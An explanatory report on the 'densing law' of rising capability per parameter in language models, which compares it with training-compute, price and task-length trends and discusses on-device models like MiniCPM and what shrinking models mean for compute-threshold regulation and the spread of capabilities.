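In an example from the LessWrong analysis, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperforms Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which came out about seven and a half months earlier, even though the newer model took about a tenth of the compute to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which means it uses only some of its parameters for each token (about 3 billion of 30 billion). Yet it costs more to use, because its price per token is similar and it generates many more tokens.

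Xiao and colleagues recognised this problem and suggested a future version of density based on inference compute, the operations needed to run a model. It would divide the inference compute that a reference model needs for a given score by the compute that the evaluated model actually uses. If the reference model has N̂ parameters and writes T̂ tokens, this becomes

ρ_inference = (N̂ × T̂) / (N × T)

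The new measure is the old density multiplied by T̂/T, so a model that reasons at length loses some or all of the advantage of its small size. To use this measure, researchers would first have to decide how long the reference models may reason, since those models could also improve their scores by writing more. The published densing results avoid this issue because they cover base models with basic prompts, but for the same reason they provide little evidence about the cost of reasoning models.

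### Claims of confirmation from Meta and METR

Press coverage in 2026 presented two other trends as confirmation of the densing law. One comes from Meta, which released the model Muse Spark in April 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta says it can match Llama 4 Maverick, released a year earlier, with "over an order of magnitude less compute". A tenfold fall in a year corresponds to a halving time of 3.6 months, close to the densing law's rate.

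But Meta was describing training compute. According to *Life After Llama*, the company has not disclosed how many parameters Muse Spark has, so nobody can calculate the model's density. The "scaling ladder" in Meta's announcement is a plan to test each generation of models before training a larger one, not a measure of efficiency over time. Meta's claim is reasonable evidence of fast catch-up within one company, though it depends on how efficient Llama 4 Maverick was to begin with.

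The other trend comes from METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person needs to do it, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. In January 2026 it reported that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with 109 days in its previous analysis. The doubling time is 131 days when measured from 2023 and 196 days when measured from 2019.

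The doubling times for task length since 2023 and 2024 are not far from the densing law's 3.5 months, or about 107 days, but they describe how much the best models can do, whatever their size. No known formula converts the length of a task into a number of parameters. The growth in task length also reflects larger training runs. Tadepalli uses an estimate that attributes only 46% of it to algorithmic progress and the rest to more training compute. The similar doubling times are a coincidence unless someone shows a connection between task length and capability per parameter.

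### The rates side by side

| Source | Quantity | Change per year | Halving or doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues, journal version | Highest capability density of open base models | 11-fold rise | 3.5 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Training compute for a given loss | 2.7-fold fall | 8.4 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Training compute for a given capability | 6-fold fall | 4.6 months |
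| LessWrong analysis | Lowest training compute for a given index score | 16- to 57-fold fall | 2.1 to 3 months |
| Xiao and colleagues, prices | Price per token at GPT-3.5 level | 25-fold fall | 2.6 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Price of a given benchmark score | 5- to 10-fold fall | 3.6 to 5.2 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, algorithms only | Hardware-adjusted price of a given score, open-weight models | 3-fold fall | 7.6 months |
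| Gundlach and colleagues, frontier | Cost of running the best models on a benchmark | 3- to 18-fold rise | 2.9 to 7.6 months |
| METR, since 2024 | Length of task completed half the time | 17-fold rise | 2.9 months |

The compute required for training and the density of models can change at different rates. If developers keep the number of training tokens per parameter constant, compute is proportional to the square of the parameter count. A 6-fold annual fall in required compute then allows a model to shrink by a factor of only √6, or about 2.4, each year, so density doubles about every nine months. For density to rise 11-fold a year under the same condition, required compute would have to fall about 116-fold a year, which is faster than any central estimate in the table.

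Density can grow faster than this if developers train on more tokens per parameter, as they have done. The ratio rose from about 22 in Llama-1-65B to nearly 1,900 in Llama-3-8B. Another increase by the same factor would require about 1,300 trillion tokens for an 8-billion-parameter model, so this source of growth is unlikely to continue at the same pace.

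## Small models on devices and the spread of capabilities

### ModelBest's case for small models

ModelBest makes language models that run directly on phones, cars, computers and robots. The company grew out of Tsinghua University's natural language processing laboratory in 2022. Liu Zhiyuan, who co-authored the densing law paper, is its co-founder and chief scientist, according to 智东西's *中国最大端侧模型独角兽，启动IPO* (2026). In August 2026 the company began preparing for a stock-market listing in China after raising more than 5 billion yuan in the first half of the year. Its valuation had passed US$2.8 billion by July, according to Yu's *Edge AI becomes China's next battleground as ModelBest tops US$2.8 billion valuation* (2026).

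ModelBest therefore has a direct commercial interest in the densing law, because it profits if customers expect small models to do the work of large ones. Its researchers also helped build the reference models, and its MiniCPM-3-4B was one of the two densest models in the first paper. This interest is a good reason to give extra weight to outside tests, though it does not make the law wrong, since other companies' models show the trend too.

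The business case for running models on devices starts with a shortage of computing power, which Tsinghua University describes as a major bottleneck for both training and using language models. US export controls make the shortage worse in China. A model on a phone needs no data centre, works without a network connection and keeps private data on the device. 郑 writes in *面壁智能启动IPO辅导* that phone makers find it slow and expensive to send every routine request to a server, so many now plan to handle simple tasks on the phone and harder ones remotely. MiniCPM models have entered the supply chain for Samsung's flagship phones. ModelBest's chief executive, Li Dahai, expects independent developers to supply 70% of the market for models on devices, although phone makers such as Xiaomi are investing in their own models.

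Xiao and colleagues conclude from this case that developers across the field should aim for the highest density instead of the highest performance. They argue that a new model has a short commercial life because a cheaper model of equal ability will appear about three months later. A developer that spends heavily on one very large model may not have time to recover the cost. This advice suits a company that sells small models. But the developer of the most capable model can charge for work that no other model can do, at least until competitors catch up, and makers of small models often rely on larger ones to produce training data.

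### Cheaper chips and compressed models

As chips improve, a device of a given price can run larger models. Xiao and colleagues combine this with the growth in density, using an estimate that computing power at a fixed price doubles every 2.1 years, or 767 days. The two growth rates add up, so the combined doubling time T, in days, follows from

1/T = 1/99 + 1/767

which gives 88 days. On this estimate, the effective size of the largest model that a chip of a given price can run doubles about every three months. The journal version's slower growth in density would make it 94 days. Nearly nine tenths of the combined rate comes from density, so any error in the density trend carries over almost in full.

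The calculation also assumes that computing power limits which models a device can run. On a phone, memory is often the tighter limit, because the whole model has to fit in it and the chip must read from it every parameter used for each token. A model with 4 billion parameters takes up 8 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and 2 gigabytes at 4 bits. Quantization, which stores parameters with fewer bits, is one of the main ways to fit a model onto a phone. It does not increase density, because the number of parameters stays the same.

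Other methods do reduce the number of parameters. Pruning removes the parts of a network that seem to matter least, and developers often combine it with distillation. Xiao and colleagues compared five compressed models with their larger originals. Llama-3.1-minitron-4B and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B and 3B came from Llama-3.1-8B, while Google's Gemma-2-2B and 9B came from Gemma-2-27B. Only Gemma-2-9B was denser than its original. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the other four had too little training after compression.

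The comparison covers only five models, a small sample, and assumes that density does not depend on size. If small models are less dense than large ones made by the same process, compression may not be the cause of the lower density. A developer choosing a model for a phone also needs to compare a compressed model with one of the same size trained from scratch.

Distillation can raise a model's scores considerably without increasing its size. In data compiled by Epoch AI, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 47% on GPQA Diamond, while a model of the same size and family trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 scored 62%. The distilled model writes out long reasoning before it answers, so some of the gain comes from using more computation per answer.

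### Recent MiniCPM models in outside tests

MiniCPM5-2B scored 17 on the version of the Artificial Analysis index in use in July 2026 and ranked first among models with fewer than 4 billion parameters, according to 智东西's *手机、座舱、具身，中国最大端侧独角兽低调交出高分卷* (2026). In December 2026 a newer and larger model, MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B, scored 11, the highest score of any open-weight model with fewer than 4 billion active parameters, according to Artificial Analysis (2026).

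Artificial Analysis has changed the tests in its index, and scores from different versions are not comparable, so the lower score does not mean that the newer model is worse. For example, Qwen3-30B-A3B-2507, an Alibaba model with about 3 billion active parameters, scored 53 on the version used in 2025, while the record for models of this kind in December 2026 was 11.

Models tested on the same version can be compared:

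| Model | Index score, December 2026 | Total parameters | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2 Horizon MoVA 36B A4B | 14 | 36 billion | about 4 billion |
| MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B | 11 | 15 billion | 2.77 billion |
| Muse Glimmer 30B (Meta) | 6 | 30 billion | about 30 billion |

The MiniCPM model beat Muse Glimmer, so it must also be denser, by a factor of at least 2 if we count total parameters and at least 11 if we count only active ones. Counting active instead of total parameters multiplies the MiniCPM model's density by 5.4, which equals eight and a half months of progress at the journal version's rate. Density could therefore appear to jump just because developers had adopted mixture-of-experts designs.

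For phones, total parameters are usually the better measure, because the device has to store all of them. At 4 bits each, 15 billion parameters take up 7.5 gigabytes, while a model with only 2.77 billion takes up 1.4 gigabytes. For a data centre that serves many users at once, active parameters are a better measure because they determine the number of operations per token. The formula in the 2024 paper has only one parameter count, so anyone who extends the trend to mixture-of-experts models should report results for both total and active parameters.

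Neither count reflects the length of the answers. MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B writes about 84,000 tokens for each task in the index, compared with 96,000 for K2 Horizon MoVA. A task takes about 10 minutes on OpenBMB's servers and would take 70 minutes on a phone that generated 20 tokens a second.

Artificial Analysis also found that the model scored higher than the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8 on a test of factual knowledge (−2 against −6). The test deducts points for made-up answers, so a model can do well by declining to answer instead of guessing. The result is therefore compatible with Li's finding that the number of facts a model of a given size can recall has barely grown.

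### From the frontier to a gaming computer

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models that fit on a single high-end gaming card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090 at under $2,500, matched the performance of the world's best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. On GPQA Diamond, for example, LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B scored 74% in July 2025, one point below OpenAI's o1 from December 2024. On LMArena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, Google's Gemma 3 27B overtook the May 2024 version of GPT-4o after ten months.

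Epoch AI warned that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in practical use may be somewhat longer. *How far behind are open models?* compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks and found that open models of all sizes were 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. If the difference between public and private benchmarks is similar for small models, the real lag for models that run on a gaming card could exceed a year.

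Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a dated list of the group's research, has no newer estimate for consumer cards as of late October 2026. It does have newer figures for open-weight models of any size, which have trailed closed models by an average of four months since January 2026 and by 6 to 7 months in cybersecurity. The lag for models that fit on a consumer card must be at least as long, because those models can't be ahead of the best open models overall.

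A forecast by Osman (2026), in *The Desktop Frontier*, is close to what the densing law implies. Osman expects an RTX 5090 to run a model as capable as GLM 5.2, one of the leading open models of 2026, in about 18 months. The card's 32 gigabytes can hold roughly 50 billion parameters at 4 bits each, with some space left for the text the model is processing. At the journal version's rate, a model of that size would match the capability of a 1-trillion-parameter model after 15 months.

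### The argument that control will weaken

Governments can control a capability more easily when people need a large data centre to use it, or have to go through a company that hosts the model. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that hosted models are getting 5 to 10 times cheaper each year, but the host can still refuse a request or close an account. Nobody can do this to a person who runs an open-weight model at home. Epoch AI concluded in *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) that frontier capabilities will probably become widely available without restrictions in under a year, which leaves regulators with fewer options.

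*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) provides further evidence that models are shrinking. Puri, a researcher at RAND, used results for more than 5,000 open models on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The size needed for an average score of 35% on six tests fell about tenfold in a year, or by half every 3.6 months. This rate is very close to the densing law's and does not depend on its reference models. However, the two analyses are only partly independent because both use the BBH and MATH tests. Puri also tracked the 25th percentile of size among models above each score, which can fall because people submit more small models as well as because the technology improves.

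Puri then used past cases to estimate the computing power needed for disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning and deepfake campaigns. Consumer hardware was enough for nearly all of them. Ten V100s, older data-centre chips that together cost a few thousand dollars on eBay, exceeded even the highest estimate. But the simulation measured only the computing load. It assumed that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters are good enough for the work, which Puri acknowledges is not fully proven.

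Regulators could respond by lowering the computing threshold for restrictions, but Puri found that ordinary work such as predicting protein structures or transcribing customer calls takes more computation than any of the campaigns. A limit that stopped the campaigns would also block much legitimate research and business. Checks built into the chips could in principle detect misuse on a private computer. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects that such checks would create a security vulnerability in all advanced AI hardware and might allow governments to monitor everything that runs on it.

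The densing law adds a timetable to this argument. Shrinking a model from 1 trillion parameters to 4 billion, a size that fits on a phone, takes about eight halvings:

log₂(1,000 / 4) ≈ 8, and 8 × 3.5 months = 28 months

Counting from December 2026, a phone could match a current trillion-parameter model in about 28 months, by April 2029. The date depends heavily on how quickly the required model size halves. If it halves every 4.6 months, as in the longer MMLU comparison, the same reduction takes 37 months, and if it halves once a year, the reduction takes eight years.

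Several things could make the real wait much longer. Much of the past growth in density came from increasing training data at a pace developers can't sustain. Small models also can't store as many facts: at 2 to 4 bits per parameter, a trillion-parameter model could hold 250 to 500 gigabytes, and a 4-billion-parameter model only 1 to 2 gigabytes. The phone could look up missing facts in a database or online, but the model itself would match the larger one only in skills such as reasoning and programming. Even a small model that equals a larger one on benchmarks may do worse on long or unusual tasks. And people get the capability on their phones only if a developer releases the small model.

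### Smaller models and legal thresholds

Smaller models make a capability easier to run, but they do not by themselves weaken regulations based on training compute. The European Union's AI Act, for example, uses a threshold of 10^25 training operations to identify models that pose systemic risk.

Suppose one developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens, which takes about 10^25 operations. Another developer then matches its performance with a 50-billion-parameter model trained on 34 trillion tokens. The new model has twice the density and needs half the memory, but its training compute is the same, so the threshold still applies to it.

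A capability drops below the threshold only when developers can produce it with less training compute. Epoch AI's central estimate is that the compute needed falls 6-fold each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^25 operations today would take about 1.7 × 10^24 in a year and less than 3 × 10^23 in two. A fixed threshold would then miss models as capable as those it was meant to cover.

Over many halvings, however, the two trends have to converge. A 4-billion-parameter model would need more than 400 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 operations, about 28 times as many as Meta used for Llama-3-8B. If a model of that size ever matched today's trillion-parameter models, its training would almost certainly stay below the threshold. The 28-month extrapolation therefore also implies a large fall in training compute, and the evidence for such a rapid fall is weaker than for rising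 density.

Developers can also stay below a training threshold in ways that have little to do with density. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that they can distil or reuse an existing model, and that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute. Letting a model reason for longer when it is used can also make it more capable without additional training.

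### Leaders and defenders also advance

Greater efficiency helps the largest developers as well. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe two effects of cheaper training. Through the access effect, more people can afford to train a model of a given performance. Through the performance effect, everyone can train a better model for the same money. In their notation,

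p = f(i)

where p is performance, i is the amount spent on training compute, and f improves over time as hardware and algorithms do. A small developer reaches last year's best performance, but a large one with the same methods moves further ahead. The lead can even widen, because large developers have increased their spending faster than others. The frontier is certainly still moving. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its capabilities index have risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

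Pilz and colleagues conclude that dangerous capabilities will usually appear first in the models of a few large developers. Governments can therefore still address the most severe risks by overseeing the largest training runs, at least for a time. The interval before a capability spreads gives governments a chance to prepare, and in that time large developers could use their more advanced models to find and fix software vulnerabilities. For models that run on gaming cards, Epoch AI's estimate suggests this interval is 6 to 12 months, or somewhat longer after allowing for benchmark tuning.

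In the basic model, everyone has to train their own AI systems. But as Pilz and colleagues note, a large developer can publish a system's parameters, which can't be undone and lets others avoid the cost of training. Density matters most in this case, because the system's size then determines who can run it.

A lead in capability also does not always protect people. If performance reaches a ceiling, smaller developers catch up and the leaders have little advantage to use for defence. In some fields, attack may be much easier than defence. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a very capable protein-structure model that cannot find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one. For such cases, they suggest controlling other things an attacker needs, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

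In cybersecurity, much can depend on timing. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users. Firefox's developers had found and repaired the flaws before the attacks existed, so users needed faster updates rather than a better model for finding flaws.
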